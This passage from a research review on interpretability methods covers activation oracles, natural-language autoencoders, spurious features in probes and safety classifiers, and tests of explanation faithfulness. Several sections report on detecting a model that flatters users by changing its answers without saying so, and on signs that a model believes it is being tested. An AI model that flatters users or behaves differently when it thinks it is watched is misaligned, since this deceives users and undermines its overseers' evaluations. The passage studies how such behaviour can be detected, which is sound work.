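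However, "privileged access" may overstate this advantage. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the target, did just as well, and Llama-3.1-70B improved greatly once the researchers trained a projection to convert the target's activations into its own format. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from having compatible activations, and Li and colleagues report that explanations improve with the similarity between the two models. A verbalizer made from the probe's own network is therefore the sensible choice for explaining a probe. Success on latents may still not carry over to probes, since the correlation was only 0.32 for activation differences, which are contrasts, as probe directions are.

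### Recovering the text, or guessing

A verbalizer can give correct answers about an activation without extracting anything that wasn't already in the prompt, as Millicent Li and colleagues argued in a 2025 study. In the study's main test, as Karvonen and colleagues describe it, researchers fine-tuned a model on facts about fictional people, then prompted it with only a person's name. A verbalizer that merely reconstructed the prompt couldn't name the person's favourite food. LatentQA models did slightly better than chance, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. On their own version of the test, Karvonen and colleagues' oracles for open models got about 14% of answers right, compared with 5% without training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Some of the missing answers may not have been in the activations, because the fine-tuned models themselves did badly on yes-or-no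 questions about the same facts.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, reported further failures. In one experiment, a model worked on problems that were either complete or missing a key number. The researchers gave the oracle only the activations from 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that occurred in both situations. For 53 of the phrases, the oracle gave the same verdict in both situations. In another experiment, the model changed its answer to please the user without mentioning the user in its reasoning. An oracle distinguished these cases from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.60. A linear probe reached 0.77, though the researchers tested it on its own training data. On a separate set of questions, about half of the oracle's answers were vague or generic.

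In a reply, Bauer, De Schamphelaere, Karvonen and colleagues argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that much of the apparent failure comes from poor calibration, because oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. On a similar task about pleasing the user, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, but its relative confidence in "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83. Poor calibration can't fully explain the 0.60 above, because that figure was already an AUROC. Newer oracles may be better. One in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) averaged 0.849 over five evaluations, with 0.829 for sycophancy.

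Bauer and colleagues also found that oracles did better with activations from many tokens. On a task about why a model was about to change its approach, the average mark rose from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5 when the oracle received 50 activations instead of one. A probe has only one weight vector, so it can't benefit in this way, but the oracle can still be sampled repeatedly on that vector. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Of the answers that at least eight of ten samples agreed on, 94.3% were right, but only about a fifth of the items had such an answer. The researchers still describe oracles as hallucinating frequently.

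A weight vector has no surrounding text for a verbalizer to recover, but the verbalizer can still guess from its own knowledge. Jakkli and colleagues found that an activation oracle sometimes revealed more about topics censored in China when it received no activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a later version of their work, recommends running the oracle without activations as a standard check. For a probe, a researcher could also give the verbalizer random directions and see whether its descriptions sound equally convincing.

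If a description doesn't mention a feature, that is also weak evidence that the direction lacks it. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports that some fine-tuned oracles failed to name a particular concept, usually while answering confidently, although a linear probe could still find the concept inside the oracle. An oracle that failed in this way on full stops would make the complaint probe look sound even if the probe relied on them.

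### Identifying a vector without explaining it

NLAs seem to have a built-in test, since a bad description should lead to a bad reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld object that the test shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the vector. Suppose the complaint probe's vector combines anger with final full stops, and the description is "a formal letter of complaint". Formal letters usually have full stops, so the reconstructor, which is a language model, may well restore both parts. The description would then get a high reward without mentioning full stops, the feature that matters.

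Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed the method, warn that nothing in the training objective forces a description to be faithful. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) repeats this warning and notes that users still rely mainly on the reconstruction score. Anthropic advises looking for recurring themes instead of trusting single claims, and corroborating findings by other methods. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does not use a test about fabricated facts to compare NLAs because the test's results varied so much between training runs with different random seeds.

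The developers often corroborate the NLA's descriptions by steering the model. When Claude was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the NLA's description mentioned a plan to end it with "rabbit". The developers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed a vector from each version and added the difference to Claude's activations. The line then ended with "mouse" about half the time. In another case, descriptions suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was treating an English-speaking user as Russian. This led the developers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts but not the replies, a flaw they could confirm by reading the data.

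In the rhyme example, steering supports a specific claim about what the model will write, but Šekrst and Geld argue that it supports claims about beliefs less well. In one experiment, the developers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description "even numbers are rewarded", and the model's choices changed accordingly. They take this as evidence of an underlying belief. But the added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may have responded as it would to a new instruction.

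The same difficulty affects NLA descriptions of a model as believing it is being tested. The developers compared test transcripts with ordinary ones, steered the model towards and away from awareness of testing, and edited prompts to be more realistic. The NLA's measure of awareness changed as expected each time. Šekrst and Geld reply that it would have changed in the same way if the activation had represented only artificial wording or benchmark formatting. Presenting test prompts and ordinary prompts each in both layouts, as Devbunova did, would help distinguish awareness from a response to format.

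## Which spurious features have explanations revealed, and would simpler checks have found them?

Descriptions from a verbalizer led Claude's developers to training examples in which the prompt had been translated but the reply had not. Researchers have found similar flaws in the data behind probes and classifiers. For text, they usually read what a sparse autoencoder's latents respond to, and for image classifiers, they search for descriptions of pictures that strongly activate a class. A much simpler check would probably have found most of the flaws in text data.

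### Academic formatting as a sign of innocence

Bricken and colleagues trained their bioweapons classifiers on synthetic harmful and harmless prompts. To see what the classifiers had learned, they read the prompts that activated the latents with the largest weights. One latent often had a large negative weight, so it counted towards "harmless". It responded to formatting instructions for academic publications, such as a request for 2,000 words with headers in italics.

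Formatting has no bearing on whether a request is dangerous. But in three of the synthetic datasets the latent was active on 10 to 15% of the prompts, most of them harmless, so a classifier could reduce its errors by treating the formatting as a sign of innocence. (One of the three was a translation of another into other languages and encodings, so they aren't independent.)

Bricken and colleagues then set the latent to zero and retrained the classifier. Performance fell on several of the synthetic test sets and stayed about the same on the only set that wasn't synthetic. The fall more likely means that the test sets had the same flaw as the training data, as they suspected, than that the classifier had lost something useful. Edited inputs confirmed that the classifier relied on the formatting, and that a classifier trained on raw activations, which had no latents to read, did too. Bricken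 and colleagues describe this work as preliminary.

### Question marks, full stops and wrong labels

Before training their final probes, Smith and colleagues noticed that their harmful prompts lacked questions, because a latent for question marks was one of the best at separating the two classes. Reading the data confirmed that every harmful example was an instruction. It remains open whether a probe's direction would have reflected this difference in formatting, because they repaired the formatting and only presumed that a probe trained on the original data would have used it.

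Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset for telling ChatGPT's writing from people's. A single latent separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. They counted the last tokens and found that the AI's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often ended in a space. Their probes used only the activation at the last token, so they would pick up this difference.

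An AUROC of 0.82 reflects a large difference. For a latent that is either on or off, the AUROC is 0.5 + (p − q)/2, where p and q are the shares of positive and negative texts on which it is on. A score of 0.82 then means that p and q differ by 64 percentage points. For example, the latent could be on for 90% of the AI's texts and 26% of the human ones. The real latent varies in strength, so the formula is only a rough guide to the imbalance.

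Their evidence is thinner for a dataset of news headlines, where the task was to pick out those published while Barack Obama was president. The best latent had an AUROC of 0.782, and its description was "strings of numbers, often with mathematical notations". Kantamneni and colleagues consider the latent spurious, and it may well be. However, GPT-4o wrote this description in the same way that it wrongly described a latent for Italian topics as one for researchers' names. Without counting the numbers in the headlines, we can't tell whether the headlines have a strange pattern or the description is wrong.

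A fourth latent exposed wrong labels instead of a spurious feature. The labels were in CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. The latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text and had an AUROC of 0.76 against the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues read the sentences that activated it despite being labelled grammatical, and many of them looked wrong. They then asked three language models to judge 1,000 random sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels.

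That figure depends on the judges. CoLA's creators had made a similar check with native English speakers and found 13% disagreement, so the language models may have been too strict. When Kantamneni and colleagues scored against the majority vote, the latent, logistic regression and the original labels were about equally accurate overall. The latent did much better than logistic regression on the sentences with disputed labels, so it must have done worse on the rest. The latent was learned without CoLA's labels, so it could not pick up their errors as a classifier trained on them does.

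### Image classifiers that return only probabilities

A company that offers an image classifier online may let users see only a probability for each class. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, describe what such a classifier responds to without using its weights, its activations or its training pictures. Their method searches for words:

1. An image generator draws a picture from a short prompt, which at the start asks for a random object.
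2. The classifier returns the probability that the picture belongs to the class under study.
3. A program compares this probability with a running average of the earlier ones and turns the result into advice, such as to continue with small changes or to try a different subject.
4. One language model uses the advice to suggest edits, and another rewrites the prompt.
5. If a prompt scores above a threshold, the program has a picture drawn from each of its meaningful words alone. It keeps the five words with the highest probabilities.

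The search stops when the classifier assigns ten pictures in a row to the class, or after 1,000 rounds. Each round takes about 15 seconds on two high-end graphics processors, so a search that uses all its rounds takes about four hours for one class.

The results include several apparent shortcuts. One of the two classifiers gave "space bar" a high probability in general scenes of typing, whether or not the key was visible. Its "horizontal bar" class often responded to straight lines, including the edges of unrelated objects. Water, waves and sea animals activated "snorkel" in the other classifier, ResNet50, and its "daisy" class responded to background vegetation instead of the flower.

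Carnemolla and colleagues support these examples with the generated pictures and with heat maps of the regions that most influenced each prediction. They chose the examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common such shortcuts are. The image generator also complicates the evidence because it too learned from photographs, so it will probably draw grass when the prompt mentions a daisy and a keyboard when the prompt mentions typing. Showing that vegetation alone can activate "daisy" would require pictures of vegetation without flowers.

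Their main measure of accuracy has a different problem. It compares the five words with the name of the class. UNBOX scored 0.64 for ResNet50 and 0.49 for the other classifier, while random words score 0.03. But if a classifier relies on typing scenes to detect space bars, a correct description should differ from the class name. Carnemolla and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that some low scores may reflect a flaw in the classifier. If so, a high score supports the method but a low score doesn't count against it, so the measure can't show whether the method finds spurious features.

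Tests with a known flaw are more informative. In Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. UNBOX found "water" for the waterbird class and "branch" for the landbird class. The team used words like these to guess which training pictures had the unusual combination, then retrained the classifier with more emphasis on the groups it handled worst. Accuracy on the worst group was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% after retraining with the true groups, so the words were accurate enough to sort pictures by background. For this test, though, the search started from "a picture of a bird", and the retraining needed the original data, which a user of an online classifier wouldn't have.

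UNBOX can also fail to find anything. Many pictures of howler monkeys in ImageNet, the dataset used to train these classifiers, show dense foliage with subtle textures. These textures are hard to describe in words, so rewording the prompt barely changed the probability and the search didn't converge.

### Two methods on the same annotated features

*Salient ImageNet* (2021) can be used to test such methods. It labels visual features in a subset of ImageNet as core, meaning part of the object, or spurious. The labels cover five internal features of a classifier for each class. Researchers have used two recent methods to try to describe these features in words.

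*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) also searches for a prompt whose pictures activate a class or an internal feature, but it uses the classifier's weights. This lets it calculate how a small change to the prompt would change the activation, and so improve the prompt step by step without training pictures. A model that handles both pictures and text then writes a report on the class from captions of the successful pictures. In a study, 100 online participants compared the generated pictures with heat maps from Salient ImageNet. They matched DEXTER's pictures more often on meaning and context, and those of an older method, DiffExplainer, more often on shape, texture and colour. The study tests whether the pictures resemble what the classifier attends to, which is easier than naming a spurious feature correctly.

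*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) requires access to the activations but not the weights. It starts with a scored list of ImageNet class names, some of which already activate the feature strongly. A small language model reads the list and proposes a new label, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the label's score is the average activation on those pictures. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the three best labels. On Salient ImageNet, LINE's pictures activated the features more strongly on average than DEXTER's, though often less strongly than DiffExplainer's, which contain visual noise that people can't interpret.

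Zaigrajew and colleagues also list the labels from both methods for six classes of a specially trained ResNet50. The table shows three of them, with the five features in the same order in both columns.

| Class | DEXTER's labels | LINE's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Bathing cap (spurious) | child, shoulder, look, baby, population | head, swimsuit, macaque, shower cap, graduation attire |
| Seat belt (spurious) | leg, face, field, railway, park | scooter mower, eye coverings, car mirror, car mirror, car mirror |
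| Daisy (core) | flower, daisy, daisy, daisy, daisy | sulphur-crested cockatoo, ground beetle, spiny, daisy, tick spider |

Zaigrajew and colleagues see strong agreement between the methods for the three classes with core features. That seems too strong a claim for daisies, where only one of the five labels matches. For the three classes with spurious features, none of the 15 labels match. Some of the differences may be superficial, since "field", "railway" and "park" could describe the view from a car, which would fit with "car mirror". But each method still gives a different answer about what the seat-belt class wrongly relies on. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute the weak result for "graduation attire" to a scoreboard that began with unrelated class names.

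The annotations also mark daisies as a class without spurious features, which appears to conflict with UNBOX's daisy example. The two results could both be right, because they concern differently trained versions of ResNet50, but the discrepancy is a reason to test the claim about vegetation before relying on it.

Both UNBOX and LINE look for descriptions whose generated pictures score highly. This can't reveal inputs that activate a feature without fitting the description, as Oikarinen and colleagues pointed out about similar tests. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore also measured how well LINE's labels for random neurons tracked the activations over a whole set of real pictures. LINE had the highest average correlation of the four methods they compared, but it was only 0.047, against 0.041 for the runner-up. Keeping three labels per neuron instead of one raised LINE's figure to 0.072. An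 image-matching model estimated how well each picture fitted each label, and its errors would lower the correlation, but the labels still capture very little of the neurons' behaviour.

Such methods also need an image generator that can produce images of what the classifier detects. Zaigrajew and colleagues warn that specialised fields such as medical and satellite imaging may lack one. Medical classifiers, though obvious candidates for auditing, may therefore be among the hardest to audit this way.

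### Would an ordinary probe have been enough?

Kantamneni and colleagues re-examined their text datasets with logistic regression on raw activations, the simplest kind of probe. For the dataset of AI and human writing, they ran the probe on 2.8 million tokens of web text and found that the highest-scoring tokens were mostly punctuation marks. For CoLA, they read the sentences that were labelled grammatical but that the probe classified as ungrammatical, and most were in fact ungrammatical. Neither check needed an autoencoder. These two examples had excited the researchers most, and they now cite them as a warning to compare interpretability methods with strong baselines.

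The researchers ran both checks after learning from the latents what to look for, which makes the checks look easier than they would have been otherwise. Someone who saw only that the probe scored punctuation highly could have dismissed it, since the probe was trained on the ends of texts, which are usually punctuation. The latent for full stops didn't prove anything by itself either, so the researchers still had to count the final tokens in both cases.

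Bricken and colleagues tried a different shortcut on the bioweapons data. They took the numbers in the raw activation with the largest weights and read the prompts on which those numbers were highest. This pointed to polite endings such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which mattered much less to the classifiers than academic formatting. But each number in an activation contributes to many features, so reading them one at a time is a weak baseline. Ranking the prompts by the probe's whole score, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with web text, would have been a fairer comparison.

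A classifier that only counts words is an even simpler check. A linear classifier assigns a weight to every word, so a reader can sort the words by weight. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) gives four words that strongly predicted a positive film review. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" made sense, but "animated" and "spielberg" were spurious. Noël used a similar classifier to show that vocabulary alone separated test prompts from ordinary ones.

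As Bricken and colleagues point out, word counts can't capture abstract features, but most of the flaws that latents exposed in text weren't abstract. The table matches each of them with a simple check.

| Flaw | Simple check | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Academic formatting in harmless prompts | Count words such as "italics" and "keywords" | Probably, if the wording is consistent |
| Questions only among harmless prompts | Count question marks | Yes |
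| Full stops at the end of AI writing | Count the last characters | Yes; counting final tokens confirmed it |
| Numbers in headlines from the Obama years | Count digits | Only if the latent's description is right |
| Wrong grammar labels | Read the sentences where a probe and the label disagree | Yes; it worked with logistic regression |

Word counts would be more likely to miss a subtler flaw, such as lies being more emotional than the true statements, because writers can express emotion in many different words.

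### Comparing the texts without a probe

A researcher can also skip the probe and ask a language model how the positive texts differ from the negative ones. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) presents a system that writes such descriptions and uses it to look for shortcuts in datasets, including datasets for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Another widely used dataset takes its examples of objective writing from film plot summaries. According to the paper, the system's description of that dataset is more accurate than the official one.

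*UNMASK* (2026) has a language model propose surface patterns directly from the training texts, each with a short piece of code that checks whether a text contains it.

A language model can read only part of a large dataset at once, and it may overlook a rare pattern. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compare datasets using latents instead. They run every text through one "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record which of about 61,000 described latents are active anywhere in the text. For each latent, they subtract the share of texts that activate it in one dataset from the share in the other. The descriptions of the latents with the largest differences show how the datasets differ.

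They compared this use of latents with two methods in which a language model reads pairs of texts and proposes differences. Each method looked for properties that distinguish one chatbot's answers from another's, and a separate language model checked how often each proposed property occurred. The properties found with latents differed more in frequency between the datasets, and finding them cost between a half and an eighth as much. The language models tended to propose broad qualities such as "flawed reasoning", while the latents identified specific ones such as asking a clarifying question. Specific properties are more useful for finding spurious features, which are often as narrow as the presence of a full stop.

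Jiang and colleagues also looked for pairs of features that occur together within a single dataset. They measured this by normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = ln( p(i, j) / (p(i) · p(j)) ) / −ln p(i, j)

Here p(i) is the share of texts in which latent i is active, and p(i, j) is the share in which both latents are. The NPMI is 0 if the latents are independent and 1 if they only ever occur together. For example, if two latents are each active on 1% of texts, and half of the texts that activate one also activate the other, the NPMI is about 0.74. Many pairs with a high NPMI are trivial, like "dog" and "pet", so the researchers kept only pairs whose descriptions had dissimilar meanings.

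To test the method, the researchers hid ten artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones. The artificial texts contained odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis or the rules of baseball in slang. The latents recovered the planted combinations. A language model that read all the texts and listed correlations found them only sometimes, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts. This is good evidence that latents can find rare combinations, although the researchers chose features that are easy to name.

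In a real dataset of internet comments, the same method found that latents for offensive language occurred with latents for race, gender and religion. An abuse classifier trained on such comments might learn to treat the mention of a religion as a sign of abuse. In a sample of web text, latents for questions and answers occurred with latents for software, because many of the texts came from a programming forum. Someone still has to look through the pairs and decide which ones matter, and tens of thousands of latents form a great many pairs.

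In the training data for Tulu-3, an open language model, they found a spurious link between a special format for maths problems and the phrase "I hope it is correct" in the answers. Tulu-3 had learned this link, and prompts in that format triggered the phrase.

### What a decomposition adds

Kantamneni and colleagues give two arguments for using latents despite their own results. The first is convenience, since Neuronpedia already has descriptions and examples for many latents. They also argue that a probe's top-scoring texts show only the most important feature, and only coarsely, while latents can separate several features and show how much each matters. In Smith and colleagues' data, for instance, the harmful and harmless prompts differed both in their use of questions and in details such as closing brackets. A list of latents could show both differences, whereas the top texts of a single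 probe might all be questions.

This is a real advantage, but a researcher could get some of it without an autoencoder. They could remove the questions and train the probe again, and the brackets might then dominate its top texts. That takes longer and has no obvious stopping point. A list of latents also has limits, since it leaves out whatever the autoencoder failed to capture and its descriptions can be wrong.

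Smith and colleagues are unsure how much they needed the latents. They write that with only linear probes, and without reading the data by hand, it isn't clear they would ever have noticed the missing questions. But they also write that they could plausibly have found the flaws without an autoencoder, given more time, and cite Kantamneni and colleagues' results in support. The two statements are compatible if the main benefit of latents is speed.

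Smith and colleagues also remark that autoencoders had so far seemed useful for investigating "datasets as much as models". Their own case supports this, because they found the question-mark latent by comparing its average strength on the harmful and harmless prompts, nearly the same calculation that Jiang and colleagues use to compare two datasets. That comparison doesn't involve a probe, so it can't show what a probe would learn. In the tests that set two features against each other, a probe mostly followed whichever feature moved the average activation further, and a real dataset may contain several flaws of different strengths. Of the text cases here, only academic formatting has direct evidence, from edited inputs, that a trained classifier relied on it.

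## How faithful are explanations when what was learned can be checked independently?

Nobody knows in advance what most real probes have learned, so a wrong explanation can easily go unnoticed. Researchers can therefore test explanation methods on a system whose behaviour they already know, because they programmed it or planted a cue in its training data. They can also intervene on a network by removing something it depends on according to the explanation. If the explanation is correct, the output should change.

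An explanation may miss a feature that affects the score, which can leave a flawed classifier in use. It may also name a feature that has no effect, which can lead people to repair or reject a sound classifier.

### Functions with known behaviour

In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) wrote more than 2,000 small functions and asked language models to describe them. Some functions did arithmetic or rearranged letters, and others imitated parts of a neural network. An "entity" function scored a word from 0 to 1 by how closely it related to a hidden concept such as road transport, much as a probe scores a text. A "relation" function might return a country's capital, sometimes with a planted exception, such as "undefined" for every country in South America.

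The describing model worked in three settings. In the first, it chose its own inputs and ran the function on them. In the second, it received ten examples, two related to the function and eight unrelated. In the third, it received the examples and then ran its own experiments. To score a description, another model picked which of three cases matched it, so guessing would succeed about a third of the time. The table shows the success rates for GPT-4, the best of the four models tested.

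| What GPT-4 worked from | Entities | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Its own experiments | 56% | 78% |
| Ten examples | 89% | 74% |
| Ten examples, then experiments | 89% | 92% |

GPT-4 failed to adequately describe 48% of functions across all types when it relied on its own experiments. One reason was that the models searched too narrowly, tending to start with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids. Someone explaining a probe can find better starting examples by using the probe to rank a corpus, and the results for relations suggest then letting the explaining model try more inputs.

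The models sometimes missed exceptions that affected only a small part of the inputs. Schwettmann and colleagues note that in a real network such exceptions could come from bias in the training data, so missing them is the most serious error for someone looking for spurious features. The scoring was lenient about these omissions because only two of the ten test cases for a relation with an exception came from the exception. The description "turns countries into their capitals" could get eight out of ten without mentioning that South America was an exception. The test was also lenient about functions that rearranged text. GPT-4 scored 82% on the test for these functions, but the code it wrote reproduced only 23% of them.

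Llama-2, an open model from Meta, often made up a function's outputs without running it. All of these models date from 2023, and current ones would probably do much better. But a better model wouldn't fix a test that a description can pass without mentioning the exception.

### A planted cue that nobody mentions

In FIND, the instructions for the numeric functions included a hint that part of the range might behave differently. Someone auditing a classifier usually gets no such hint. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation with image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They tested heat maps of the pixels that matter to a prediction, scores for how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has defined, and rankings of the most influential training pictures, but not written explanations.

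They give the example of an engineer who takes over a classifier for knee arthritis without knowing that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray. To create classifiers like this, they altered the training pictures of one class by adding a tag or stripes, or by blurring the background. Then they added the same cue to new pictures that the classifier had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these pictures switched to the cue's class, they counted the classifier as flawed. If fewer than 10% switched, whichever cue and class they tested, they counted it as sound. They therefore knew what each classifier relied on before they looked at any explanation.

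When a picture contained the tag, the heat maps for a flawed classifier highlighted it. But a user who doesn't suspect the tag may inspect only pictures without one, where a heat map has no tag to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues found that none of the methods conclusively revealed the flaw in this situation. Heat maps and concept scores were also poor at revealing the blurred background, even when the researchers were looking for it.

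The heat maps also produced false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the cue, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. For tagged pictures of dogs, the simplest kind of heat map scored 0.71 when the classifier relied on the tag and 0.76 when it didn't. A highlighted tag was therefore no evidence that the classifier used it. The concept scores were less prone to false alarms, but they can only test concepts that someone has defined.

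The researchers then asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a classifier of dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median answers.

| What people saw besides the predictions | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Flawed, no warning | Flawed, warning |
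|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, the explanations made people more cautious about the flawed classifier but didn't lead them to reject it. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores gave it a median rating below 3. The warning also lowered the median for the sound classifier from 4 to 3 among people who saw no explanation, so some of the caution came from the warning alone.

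*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on cues the user doesn't know about. It argues, more optimistically, that some types may reveal such cues.

Like heat maps, explanations that a language model writes from examples can't reveal a tag that none of the examples contain. Explanations based on the vector alone avoid this problem, but they can still miss a planted feature. De Schamphelaere and colleagues' generated texts, for example, missed the three-digit codes.

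### Confident explanations of neurons

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* measured missed and invented features separately in GPT-4's explanations. Huang and colleagues randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8 in the work of Bills and colleagues. For each explanation, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each into a sentence. If the neuron was inactive on one of these words or phrases, the explanation was too broad. They also searched a large corpus for words on which the neuron was active and checked whether the explanation covered them.

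Precision was 64%, meaning the neurons were inactive on more than a third of the things their explanations named. Recall was 50%, meaning the explanations left out half of the things that activated the neurons. One neuron, described as responding to "days of the week", was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". It was also active in a sentence that contained no weekday and was about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, described as responding to four-digit years, was active on 1959 but not on 2003.

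Still, the explanations had an F1 score of 0.56, compared with zero when Huang and colleagues paired them with random neurons. The test was also strict, because it counted any activation above zero. Among the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, so an original score of 0.95 was no more reassuring than one of 0.8. The correlation would have been weak anyway, because the sample included only neurons with high scores.

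Some errors come from ambiguous wording. Huang and colleagues ask whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2003. The explanation's precision depends on how a reader interprets the phrase.

For the causal test, they used prompts that the model should complete correctly, such as "The year after 2023 is". They ran the model on each prompt but replaced the neuron's activation with the one it had for a different year, say 1998. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should change to 1999. They found no evidence that the neurons worked this way. The explanations could still be right about when the neurons were active, because if information about the year is spread over many neurons, changing one of them may have no effect.

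Another result from the same work suggests that the information was spread out. Huang and colleagues trained small probes on groups of neurons to predict whether a word fitted an explanation. F1 was 0.73 with 16 neurons whose explanations were similar to the one under test, and 0.69 with 16 random neurons from a layer. A probe can therefore detect a concept from neurons whose explanations never mention it.

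### Removing what a probe found

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed a way to test whether a network uses the information that a probe detects. They worked with BERT on its task of predicting words, and their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe for a property, such as each word's part of speech, on the activations from the last layer.
2. Remove the probe's direction w from every activation h, which leaves h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w. The new activation has a dot product of zero with w.
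3. Train another probe on what is left and remove its direction too, and continue until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the remaining activations to the part of BERT that predicts words, and measure how much its accuracy has fallen.

Any large change to the activations could reduce accuracy, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%, because in this version of the test the input included the word it had to predict.

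| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction without the property | Without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Ends of phrases | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

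Probes could detect the starts and ends of phrases quite well, but removing this information did not harm word prediction. Removing information about parts of speech harmed it a lot. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property harmed word prediction, though six properties are too few to establish much.

The method is less precise for properties with many labels. To erase the 45 tags, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 585 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing 585 random dimensions was enough to cut accuracy to 56.5%. To check whether they had removed more than the tags, they gave BERT the correct tags back and retrained its last step. Accuracy recovered to 92.7%, so the missing tags could account for most of the damage.

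The result for phrases also depends on the task. When the word was hidden from BERT, removing information about where phrases start lowered its accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5. Removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point. The last layer seems to use phrase boundaries slightly when predicting a hidden word. Earlier layers may use them more, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that this is why the last layer barely uses them.

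Readers could therefore learn almost nothing about how BERT predicts words from the explanation "responds to the ends of phrases", even if it perfectly describes what the probe detects.

### A truth probe and the model's answers

Tiwari and colleagues applied the same idea to parts of a probe in their preprint of September 2026. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, instructed it to answer incorrectly, and looked at whether it replied "True" or "False". Their probe was a published truth direction, which separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. To remove a set of latents, they subtracted each latent's strength times its direction from the activation, then let the model continue:

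h′ = h − (z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …)

Removing latents that ranked high on both the probe's list and the model's list changed up to 27% of answers, but reaching 27% required removing 54 latents. The next table gives a fairer comparison, with 16 latents in every set and results averaged over five runs. The last column shows the change in the probe's score relative to its original size.

| Latents removed | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's score |
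|---|---|---|
| Chosen by contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| On both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest on the model's list | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The most aligned latents moved the probe's score about three times as much as the latents on both lists, but changed half as many answers. We would therefore learn something about the probe from an accurate description of the most aligned latents, but rather little about the model's answers.

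The first row is more encouraging because the latents that contributed most to the probe's score also had the largest effect on the model. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the probe's entire direction, 18.1% of answers changed, hardly more than the 17.6% for these 16 latents. So the direction did affect the model's answers. The failure was specific to ranking latents by alignment alone, as Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge.

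The fourth row weakens their result that the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. They built the model's list from gradients, which measure how much the answer would change if a latent became slightly stronger or weaker. A latent can have a large gradient while being inactive, and removing an inactive latent does nothing. Alignment, which they used for the probe's list, also ignores how active a latent is. The overlap therefore doesn't measure how much the probe has in common with what the model really uses.

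It is also unclear what the latents on both lists represent. In one run with 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way. The model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, which explains part of the imbalance, but "True" answers were still nearly three times as likely to change as "False" ones. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the latents carry evidence that a statement is true, but the latents could produce the same result by making the word "True" more likely whatever the statement. As with descriptions from verbalizers, a change in behaviour doesn't show that the description of its cause is right.

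The effect also varied in size, reaching 31% with 96 latents but falling to 10% with 126, because the lower-ranked latents pushed the answer in the opposite direction. With 16 latents, it was 24% for statements about Spanish translations and zero for statements about classes of animals. The main results come from one model, one layer, one autoencoder and one task. Tiwari and colleagues did not score any written explanations.

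### Right about the reconstruction, wrong about the probe

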